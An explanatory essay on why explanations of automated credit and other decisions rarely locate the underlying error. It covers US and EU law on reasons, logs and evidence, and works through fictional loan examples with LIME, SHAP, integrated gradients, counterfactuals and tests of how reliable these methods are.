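For decades, American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. In the scorecard example, the bank could name the applicant's missed payments, but it could not report only that she had 470 points and needed 500.

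Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. An applicant could therefore read "length of residence" without learning whether she had moved too recently or what length would have been enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender may not pick the closest item on the bureau's sample list of reasons if that item does not reflect the actual reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and announced that it would issue less guidance, so lenders may expect less pressure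 from it. But a circular only sets out the bureau's interpretation. The Act and Regulation B require specific reasons whether or not a circular survives, and an applicant can sue a lender that does not give them.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act is more useful for finding mistakes in the data. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied it and disclose any score it used, along with the key factors that lowered the score. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy of the report and can dispute anything inaccurate in it. The agency must investigate the dispute, usually within 30 days. Neither statute gives her a right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

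### Logs and incident reports

The AI Act's main record-keeping duties are also in the postponed part of Chapter III. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their bodies or faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit models.

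Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law requires, possibly for much longer. Where nothing requires a longer period, a deployer could delete the relevant log before a complaint is decided. OQ complained to the Hesse commissioner in October 2018 and waited until June 2020 for a decision.

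Providers must give a competent authority access to the logs if it makes a reasoned request, but no provision entitles the applicant to a copy. The amendment lets bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, obtain documents through the authority that supervises AI systems.

The amended Article 25 deals with information divided between companies. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the provider. If a second company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must generally disclose the system's known limitations and "failure modes". The European Parliament and Council also made breaches of these duties subject to fines. This cooperation could help an investigator, but the agreements are meant to help the provider comply with the Act and may not cover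 every fact needed to trace a particular error.

Article 73 comes closer to requiring an investigation of causes. Once a provider has established that its system caused or probably caused a serious incident, it must report the incident to the authorities, no later than 15 days after learning of it. The deadlines are shorter for deaths and major disruptions to infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and correct the problem. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which protects evidence that a repair might destroy.

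A wrongly refused loan would not usually count as a serious incident, because the term covers only grave harm to people, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Refusing an applicant because of her race could be such a breach, but misreading her income probably would not be. Article 73 raises the same question about dates as Article 86, because the amendment did not postpone Article 73, but the article applies only to high-risk systems.

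In the meantime, an investigator has to rely on more general law. The GDPR requires organisations to process accurate data and to be able to show that they comply. It also lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need. Authorities can use these powers to obtain a record that a company wants to hide, but only if the company created one.

### Evidence in product liability cases

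The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, concerns compensation. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

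Suppose an AI system recommends the wrong dose of insulin and harms a patient. Under Article 9, if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable way, which is close to a duty to explain it.

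Article 10 allows the patient to win some cases without finding the fault. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use.

If the evidence is so complex that the claimant would face excessive difficulty in proving that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, she need only show that one or both are likely, and the court presumes what she cannot prove. Under the preamble, she need not explain how the AI system works to show this difficulty. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, so it has a reason to keep records that would show its product worked properly.

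The court can therefore assign liability without knowing the cause. The patient would receive compensation, but the manufacturer might still not know what to repair. The refused loan applicant gains little from the directive, because it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. The Commission also proposed a directive on fault-based claims involving AI, with its own rules on disclosing evidence, but decided in 2025 to withdraw it.

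### What a refused applicant can obtain today

An applicant refused credit in the EU in October 2026 can request copies of her personal data from the bank and the credit agency, including any score or profile they created, and have mistakes corrected. If the refusal was solely automated, or the bank drew strongly on the agency's score, she can also demand an explanation of the procedure actually applied. Where the automated decision rests on contract or consent, she can contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. If the bank or agency refuses her request, she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court, although OQ and CK both spent years doing so.

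She has a weaker claim to an explanation if a loan officer made a real decision with the model's help. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, will strengthen her claim from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing for any part of a creditworthiness assessment, the consumer will be able to request a clear explanation, give her own view and have the lender review the decision.

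Whether any of this reveals an error depends on where the error is. If the agency recorded two missed payments that never happened, she can find them in her data without knowing anything about the model. If the agency's record is correct but the bank's software misread it, an explanation based on missed payments would contradict the record, so she would know that something had gone wrong but not where.

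Some errors, such as running an outdated version of the model by mistake, would not show in anything she receives. The mistake might appear in the bank's records, but until December 2027 at the earliest, the AI Act does not require the bank to keep a log that an investigator could check.

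## Why an explanation of a decision does not locate an error

A model can calculate correctly from false information, and an accurate explanation of the calculation may then leave out the fault. Yet people often expect an explanation to reveal what went wrong. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), for example, holds that investigators must be able to trace an AI system's reasoning to diagnose a failure.

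### A refusal with a known cause

The following example is fictional. A bank scores loan applicants with a model that has three inputs:

score = 2 × annual income in thousands of euros + 3 × years of credit history − 10 × missed payments

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 100. The average applicant earns €40,000, has eight years of credit history and has missed one payment, which gives a score of 80 + 24 − 10 = 94.

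One applicant earns €48,000 a year, has ten years of credit history and has never missed a payment. She should score 96 + 30 − 0 = 126 and get the loan. But the bank receives her monthly pay of €4,000, and a fault in its data feed stores this as her annual income. The model computes 8 + 30 − 0 = 38, and the bank refuses her.

When an applicant asks why the bank made its decision, the bank compares her with the average applicant. For each input, it subtracts the average from her stored value and multiplies the result by that input's weight in the formula.

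| Input | Stored value | Average | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income (thousands) | 4 | 40 | 2 × (4 − 40) | −72 |
| Years of credit history | 10 | 8 | 3 × (10 − 8) | +6 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 1 | −10 × (0 − 1) | +10 |

The contributions add up to −56, the difference between her score of 38 and the average of 94. These contributions are a feature attribution. The Shapley formula, which many attribution tools use, would give the same numbers for a model this simple.

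The bank can therefore tell her that low income was the main reason for the refusal. This explanation is faithful, but it omits the fault, which occurred before the model ran.

### One explanation, several histories

Suppose the data feed had worked, but a credit agency had merged the applicant's file with that of a stranger who earns €4,000 a year. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) mentions a similar mix-up, in which a lender collects public records about another person with the same name. If the merged file gave the stranger's income and the applicant's own credit history, the model would receive the same three values as before, and the contributions would again be −72, +6 and +10. They would also be the same if she really earned €4,000 a year and nobody had made a mistake.

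The bank should respond differently in each case. If the feed is faulty, engineers have to repair it and look for other applicants whose monthly pay it misread. If the agency merged two files, it has to separate them, and the stranger may need a correction too. If the applicant really earns €4,000, the refusal follows the bank's policy.

Write *f* for the model, *x* for the stored input and *R* for the reference data, here the average applicant. The explanation *E* depends only on these three things:

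E = g(f, x, R)

Any two histories that produce the same model *f*, input *x* and reference data *R* therefore produce the same explanation. Some methods use random sampling, so their results vary slightly from run to run, but this variation carries no information about where the input came from. A more advanced method would have the same limit if it used only these three things. The bank could add to its letter that the income figure came from a payroll feed, but it would have to get that from its records.

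The bank may have learned the weight of −10 for a missed payment from accurate records of past loans or from records full of mistakes, and the explanation would contain the same weight in either case.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found in a *Consent Order* (2025) that a coding error had led Equifax, one of the main American credit agencies, to send lenders inaccurate credit scores. According to National Mortgage News' *CFPB orders Equifax to pay $15 million for credit reporting errors*, Equifax found that more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores had dropped by 25 points or more. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. Even if a lender had perfectly explained how it used one of these scores, the applicant would have learned only that her credit score was low.

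*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), which examines chains of AI suppliers, asks whether explaining the last model is enough when several AI systems contribute to an output. That is not enough to find a fault, because the last model may have correctly processed faulty input from an earlier system. Explaining every model in the chain would help but would still leave out the software that passes data between them.

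### Simplified models and "why" questions

The contributions in the loan example are exact because the model only multiplies and adds, but most methods for explaining complex models build a simpler model that approximates the complex one. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares these approximations to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An expert who knows where an approximation fails can use it to predict what the system will do or to debug the system, but an applicant who does not know this may be misled.

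Attributions also depend on what the lender compares the applicant with. As Mittelstadt and his co-authors point out, a lender cannot measure the effect of a salary by removing it, because the model only accepts applicants with a valid salary. The lender has to substitute another salary, and it is unclear which. Suppose the bank compared the refused applicant with a typical successful one who earns €50,000, has twelve years of credit history and has missed no payments. Her income would now contribute −92 points, and the contribution of her credit history would change from +6 to −6. Both sets of numbers are correct, so whether her credit history helped or hurt her depends on the comparison the bank chooses.

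Mittelstadt and colleagues also draw on research into how people explain things to each other. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of what they expected. The applicant expected someone earning €48,000 to get the loan. She was refused because the feed stored her monthly pay as annual income. No method could produce this answer from the model and its input, because the €48,000 figure never reached the model.

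Partly for this reason, they prefer explanations that people can question and argue with. They also ask what records a system must keep so that people can identify inaccurate input data afterwards. A bank could meet this separate record-keeping requirement without producing an attribution.

### What error tracing needs in addition

To trace the error, an investigator needs a standard of correctness, a record of the earlier steps, and a test that repairs the suspected fault and reruns the decision.

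Without a standard of correctness, nobody can tell that the stored income of 4 is wrong. Kacianka and Pretschner (2021) make a similar point in *Designing Accountable Systems*, drawing on the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, who holds that accountability requires a "standard or measurable expectations" for judging conduct. In the loan case, the standard for the input is the applicant's true income, which her payslips can establish.

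Defining what would make the decision itself correct is harder. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision "normatively correct" if it matches the fact the bank cares about, which is whether the applicant would repay. They call it "epistemically correct" if it matches what her true characteristics justify, given the risk the bank has chosen to accept. If the model is sound, her payslips show that the refusal was epistemically incorrect. But the payslips cannot prove that she would have repaid, so an investigator who used repayment as the standard might never determine whether the refusal was an error.

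*Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner, 2016) illustrates the need for a record with a cleaning robot. Someone leaves the robot in a room with a vase and returns an hour later to find the vase broken. The robot may have hit it, but a cat could have come in through the window, or a small earthquake could have knocked it over. The robot's log shows a collision, which might have been with a wall. Collisions with walls usually come about 30 seconds apart when the robot crosses the room and 5 seconds apart when it turns, so a collision after 15 seconds suggests that it hit something else. That could still have been the cat, which then jumped into the vase. A record of the robot's position every five seconds might have shown whether the robot hit the vase.

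Kacianka and his co-authors therefore infer causes from logs combined with knowledge of how the system and the world work, and they accept that "We do not know" is sometimes the best answer. In the loan case, the investigator would need the figure the employer sent, its unit, and the figure the feed stored. If the bank had kept only the stored figure, the applicant could still prove it wrong, but the investigator might not be able to tell how the error occurred.

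The simplest test is to replace the 4 with 48 and run the model again. The score rises from 38 to 126, and the refusal becomes an approval. Freiesleben and his co-authors prove that a decision was epistemically incorrect if the model is epistemically correct and the applicant can prove that her true values differ from the stored ones and would have produced a different decision. This is enough to overturn the refusal, but it does not show where the wrong value entered, because the test would give the same result if the agency had merged two files.

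To find the source of the error, the engineers would have to repair the feed and process the original record again. If the feed was at fault, it would store 48. If the agency had merged the files, the repaired feed would still store 4, because the stranger's income was already annual.

Reversing the decision does not prove that the investigator has found the fault. The applicant would also have been approved if the bank had lowered its cut-off to 38 or recorded her credit history as 31 years, but neither the cut-off nor her recorded history was wrong. The investigator needs the standard of correctness to tell a repair from any other change that reverses the decision.

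The test can also miss real faults. Suppose that, besides the fault in the feed, the agency had wrongly recorded three missed payments. Correcting only the income would give 96 + 30 − 30 = 96, just below the cut-off, and correcting only the missed payments would give 38. An investigator who tried one repair at a time would wrongly conclude that neither fault mattered, although correcting both gives 126. Kacianka and colleagues note that defining a cause as something without which the event would not have happened fails in many cases.

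### Where the fault can lie

The fault behind a wrong decision may be in any of these places:

- The input: a stored value does not match the facts, for example because it is out of date or belongs to someone else.
- The software: code that moves, converts or combines data contains a mistake, or the bank runs the wrong version of the model.
- The labels: the records of past cases from which the model learned contain wrong outcomes, such as repaid loans marked as defaults.
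- The training: the labels are right, but the model learned a pattern that does not hold for people like the applicant.
- The objective: the developers chose the wrong thing to predict. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, cite the use of health costs as a measure of health needs.
- The human use of the output: a loan officer misreads a sound score, or follows a poor one that she should have overruled.

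An error may become visible far from where it entered. In the loan example, comparing the database with the applicant's payslips would reveal a wrong input, but the fault is in the software. If a clerk corrected her income by hand, the feed could overwrite the correction the following month.

Some people had to dispute the same information with Equifax again and again because removing an entry did not fix the process that created it. The CFPB found that companies supplying data could sometimes submit files that overwrote information Equifax might already have corrected. A deleted debt could also reappear when a new debt collector reported it.

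An investigator also has to examine how people used the output. Huang and Grote observe that a person may misuse a good prediction or compensate for a bad one, so a correct score does not guarantee a correct decision. An explanation of the score does not cover what the loan officer did with it.

### How an explanation can start the search

An explanation may prompt the applicant to look for a mistake. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, argues that someone who learns that low income caused a refusal could use this to contest the decision as based on inaccurate data. In the fictional case, the phrase "low income" might not be enough, because the applicant could assume that the bank considers €48,000 too little. If the letter also gave the stored income of €4,000, she would see the mistake immediately. She could find the same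 figure in a copy of her data, but a real credit model may use many more than three inputs, and the explanation would show her which one mattered most.

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety (2025)*, a proposed framework for Britain's National Health Service, goes further and claims that explanation methods enable traceability. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how a model reaches an output and which inputs influence it. The claim is reasonable under that definition, which does not cover where the inputs came from. Explanations serve in the framework as supporting evidence alongside tests of performance, bias and safety, and are expected to help investigators tell problems in the data from bias or an unstable model. For example, the contribution of −72 would lead investigators to check the income figure first.

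How much an applicant learns depends on which explanation she receives. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt relative to her income. The cause may be a clerical error, a wrong formula or outdated data. If the bank tells her what debt-to-income ratio would have been low enough, and her true ratio is already below that, she will know that something is wrong. But nothing ensures that the bank will choose this explanation, and it may prefer one that hides its mistake. It could truthfully say that she would have got the loan with an income of €35,000, which would alert her, or with 31 years of credit history, which would not.

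Huang and Grote therefore propose that the bank check its record with the applicant and rerun the decision if anything is wrong. This is the clearest case of an error that people can correct without an explanation or any understanding of the model, although the check works only for facts the applicant knows and can verify. They would also let applicants try a limited number of changes to the input, with help from a case worker. The refused applicant could then enter €48,000 and see the result change.

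An explanation is harder to replace with a data check when the fault is in what the model learned, because every stored value may be correct. Huang and Grote describe a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a man called Yaojun because he is vegan. A vegan diet can cause fatigue through a lack of iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. Checking his data would reveal no mistake. To challenge the prediction, he would need to learn that it depended on his diet and know enough medicine to see why that matters.

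In experiments, explanations have exposed faults of this kind. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), feature attributions identified image backgrounds that researchers had trained a model to rely on. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applied attribution to mistakes by large language models. On three of its benchmarks, measuring how strongly each part of the input influenced the output was alone enough to reveal a sign of the failure in most cases. In one case, a small model gave too little weight to the word "comma", which was essential to the correct answer, while a larger model weighted it properly. Some failures remained unexplained even after a more detailed analysis of the model's internal activity.

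Even a clear sign that a model has learned a bad pattern does not show whether a particular decision was wrong. Freiesleben and his co-authors describe an explanation suggesting that a loan applicant would have a better chance of approval if she asked for more money. If larger loans make repayment less likely, the model must be inaccurate for some applicants similar to her, but its decision about her could still be right. Her complaint would give the bank good reason to examine the model. The developers would then have to find out whether the pattern came from wrong labels, unrepresentative data or the way they trained the model.

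## How explanation methods work and where they mislead

An explanation that misdescribes what the model computed is a poor guide to an error. The contributions in the fictional loan case were exact, but complex models need more elaborate methods. Researchers proposed LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and the usual form of counterfactual explanation in 2016 and 2017. Each method requires choices that the model does not determine, such as whom to compare an applicant with, and different choices can produce different explanations.

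### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which uses a simple model to approximate a complicated model near one case. LIME needs only the case and a way to run the complicated model, not its parameters.

To explain how a model classified a post in an online newsgroup, for instance, the software:

1. makes many copies of the post, each with some words deleted at random;
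2. runs the model on every copy and records the output;
3. gives more weight to copies that resemble the original; and
4. fits a formula that predicts the model's output by adding up a number for each word present.

The formula is limited to a few words so that people can read it. The numbers attached to those words are the explanation. With images, the software greys out patches instead of deleting words.

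In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where *f* is the complicated model, each *z* is an altered copy, π(z) is that copy's weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weight falls as the distance *D* between the copy and the original *x* grows:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The model's 94 per cent accuracy on test posts had hidden a fault, which LIME revealed. The model relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

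LIME can also mislead, because its user has to set σ, which controls how quickly the weights fall. Suppose a credit model adds 10 points for each year in the current job up to four years, and deducts 10 for each year after that. An applicant has been in her job for three years, so another year would raise her score. If σ is small, only copies with about two to four years count, and LIME correctly reports a gain of 10 points a year. If σ is so large that copies with two to eight years count almost equally, the best straight line falls by about 4 points a year, and LIME wrongly reports that another year would lower her score.

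A straight line fits this model badly over the wider range. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest showing users a measure of the fit, which would at least warn the applicant.

The random copies also make explanations vary. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the uncertainty that sampling introduces into LIME. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) describe remedies such as replacing the random step with a fixed procedure. They add that explanations for two similar people may also differ because the model treats them differently, and a more stable explanation would then be less faithful.

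### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all describe an output as a starting value plus a contribution from each input. They proved that only one way of calculating the contributions has three properties:

- Local accuracy: the starting value and the contributions add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: an absent input contributes nothing.
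- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its contribution does not fall.

The result is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies it to a model's inputs. The calculation adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each input changes the output when it enters. For input *i* of *n* inputs, the formula is

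φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the output when only those inputs are present.

Suppose one bank lends only to applicants with both a steady job and a guarantor, and another lends to anyone with either. An output of 1 means approval.

| Inputs present | Both required | Either sufficient |
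|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Job only | 0 | 1 |
| Guarantor only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

An applicant has both. At the bank that requires both, her job adds 0 if it enters first and 1 if it enters second:

φ(job) = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½

At the bank that accepts either, her job adds 1 if it enters first and 0 if it enters second:

φ(job) = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

The guarantor also gets ½ at each bank, so the two explanations are identical. But if the applicant lost her job, only the bank that requires both would refuse her. Both explanations are correct, because SHAP divides the credit for an approval among the inputs. It does not predict what would happen if one input changed.

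Most models also cannot run with an input missing. Lundberg and Lee define the output for an incomplete set of inputs as the average output among people who share the known values. To simplify the calculation, they allow software to treat the inputs as independent of each other and fill the gaps with values from people in general.

These approaches can give different answers about discrimination. For example, half of a town's people might live in the north and all belong to an ethnic minority, while nobody in the south does. A bank's model receives both postcode and ethnicity but uses only postcode, refusing everyone from the north and nobody from the south. The average refusal rate is ½, so the contributions for a northern applicant must add up to the remaining ½. The original definition gives postcode and ethnicity ¼ each, because knowing her ethnicity reveals her postcode. Under the independence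 assumption, postcode gets ½ and ethnicity gets 0.

The version that assumes independence correctly describes the model's arithmetic, since the model never uses ethnicity. An investigator who saw only that version might not realise that the bank was refusing every member of the minority. To produce that version, the software also has to run the model on combinations of traits that no one in the town has, such as living in the north and belonging to the majority.

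Exact calculation is slow because each extra input doubles the number of possible sets, so 30 inputs produce more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee therefore devised Kernel SHAP, which uses a weighted regression much like LIME's to estimate the contributions from a sample of sets.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients requires access to the inside of a neural network. A gradient measures how much the output would change if an input rose slightly.

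The slope at the applicant's own values can be misleading. Suppose a score equals its only input up to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the score from 0 to 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) avoids this by averaging the slopes along a straight path from a baseline to the input, then multiplying the average by the change in the input. The baseline is a reference input meant to represent the absence of information, such as a black image. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is ½. Multiplying it by the change of 2 gives a contribution of 1.

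For input *i* of a network *F*, with baseline *x′*, the formula is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The contributions add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

The user has to choose the baseline. Suppose a bank's score is the smaller of two ratings, one for income and one for savings. An applicant rated 1 for income and 3 for savings gets a score of 1.

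| Baseline (income, savings) | Score at baseline | Contribution of income | Contribution of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On the path from (0, 0), income is always the smaller rating, so it gets all the credit. On the path from (1, 0), income never changes, so savings gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, but both of these baselines score exactly zero. With a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley value gives each rating ½ instead. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same case and consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either method's answer.

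*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Suppose a patient has a recorded level of 0, which would be fatal. If the baseline is also 0, the difference is 0, and the explanation gives blood sugar no importance. Similarly, a black baseline prevents the method from highlighting the black parts of a killer whale. A blurred copy of the image, random noise or an average over several baselines partly avoids this problem, but the user still has to choose among them.

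Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method is the only one of its type to satisfy certain requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and it supplies four new sets of requirements that single out the method. These proofs may help someone choose a formula, but they do not determine which baseline a bank should use.

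American lenders face a similar choice when they give reasons for refusing credit. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, note that the official commentary on Regulation B suggests two comparisons. A lender may identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

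### Counterfactual explanations

Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual explanation by making the change it describes and seeing whether the output changes.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell search for the smallest such change. They look for an altered input *x′* that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where *y′* is the desired output and d(x, x′) is the distance from the original input *x*. The software repeats the search with larger and larger values of λ until the model's output for *x′* is close enough to *y′*. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout.

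The result depends on how the software measures distance, because there is no natural exchange rate between, say, income and years in a job. Wachter and her co-authors suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people in the data typically differ on feature *k*. A change counts as small if people often differ by that much. This formula also tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

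They tested several distances on a small neural network that predicted first-year grades at American law schools from undergraduate grades, entrance exam scores and race. One black student had a below-average prediction, and the table shows what changes would have raised it to the average under each distance.

| Distance | Undergraduate grades | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 3.3 | 28.0 | black |
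| Squared differences, unscaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared differences, scaled by spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

The unscaled distance produced a useless answer, since American grades normally run from 0 to 4. All three answers still showed that the prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, but Wachter and her co-authors warn that this would not show that race was irrelevant to a decision, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

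Two sensible ways of measuring distance can lead to different recommendations. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the job, and another whose data make $10,000 equivalent. Suppose an applicant could qualify at either lender by earning $7,500 more or by staying in her job for one more year. The first lender's software counts the extra income as 1.5 units and the extra year as 1, so it recommends staying in the job. The second lender's software counts the income as 0.75 units and the year as 1, so it recommends earning more.

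Both recommendations are true, and the lender decides which one the applicant sees. Barocas and colleagues argue that this choice gives lenders a new kind of power. If the model also sets interest rates, for example, a lender could explain how to qualify for the loan that earns it the most money, and the applicant might never learn that a cheaper one was available.

Following the advice may not work either. An applicant who needs a higher income might change employers, which would reset her years in the job to zero and could lead to another refusal. The lender might also retrain its model while she works toward the target. Wachter and her co-authors have proposed treating the explanation as a promise, so that the lender would have to approve her if she made the recommended changes.

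A counterfactual that mentions only what a person can change may also hide the main reason for a decision. Barocas and colleagues worry that such an explanation could lead people to blame something within their control when the decision depended on race.

Wachter and her co-authors recommend offering several counterfactuals, and others, including Huang and Grote, would let people try out changes themselves. Both proposals would let the applicant choose what suits her, but enough answers would reveal the model, which companies usually want to keep secret. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that existing tools offer less variety than they could. It distinguishes explanations that give necessary reasons from those that give sufficient reasons, and shows that nearly all current tools produce only one type of sufficient reason.

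### Tests with randomised weights

An explanation can look convincing without depending on the model. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map marks the parts of an image that an explanation method identifies as important. The researchers replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, either one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, or cumulatively until nothing of the training remained. They then compared the maps from before and after. If a map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the model learned.

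In one test of explanation methods, researchers trained models on data with shuffled labels, so there was nothing real to learn, and compared the resulting maps with those from a properly trained model. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that they found some methods did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data, including guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradients as it passes them back through the network. An edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using any model, can produce a similarly persuasive map.

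Integrated gradients did better in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). On the image network Inception, the rank correlation between the original map and the new one fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised. Every tested method that left the gradients unmodified responded to the randomisation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes what such results prove, because they depend on the images and the task. In its specially built tasks, each image contained more than one object but only one determined the label, so a good map should mark that object. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

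Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier designed to be easier to interpret, and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. This result is reassuring but modest, because a map could change whenever the parameters change and still mark the wrong part of the image.

### Disagreement and impossibility

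Different explanation methods often disagree about which inputs mattered to the same output. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022), 84 per cent of data scientists said they encountered this problem in their daily work.

In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied LIME, integrated gradients and a simple gradient method to a model that looks for security flaws in computer code. For the same piece of code, one method scored the command "wcscpy" as counting towards the model's output, another as counting against it, and the third as hardly mattering. A developer could not tell from these results whether to investigate the command.

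Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Bove and colleagues expect LIME and SHAP to differ even when both are faithful, because they rest on different assumptions. Similarly, integrated gradients and the Shapley value divide credit differently for the score based on the smaller of two ratings, though neither is wrong. But few applicants would know which assumptions were used to produce the chart they were shown.

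*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. It might be more useful to decide exactly what the user wants to know and then choose a method that measures it.

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, a 2024 *PNAS* paper by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, gives mathematical support for this approach. It covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the output's difference from the baseline, and linear if the contributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the contributions for each. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for flexible models such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing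 at some common tasks, including predicting how the output would respond to a small change in an input.

A model with one input shows why. The baseline is an income of €40,000, which scores 90, and an applicant earns €48,000, which scores 98. Because income is the only input, completeness requires its contribution to be +8, whatever the scores in between. In one model, the score rises by 1 point for every extra €1,000. In another, it rises to 106 at €44,000 and then falls by 2 points for every extra €1,000, reaching 98 at €48,000. A pay rise of €1,000 would increase the applicant's score under the first model and reduce it under the second, but income's contribution is +8 in both explanations.

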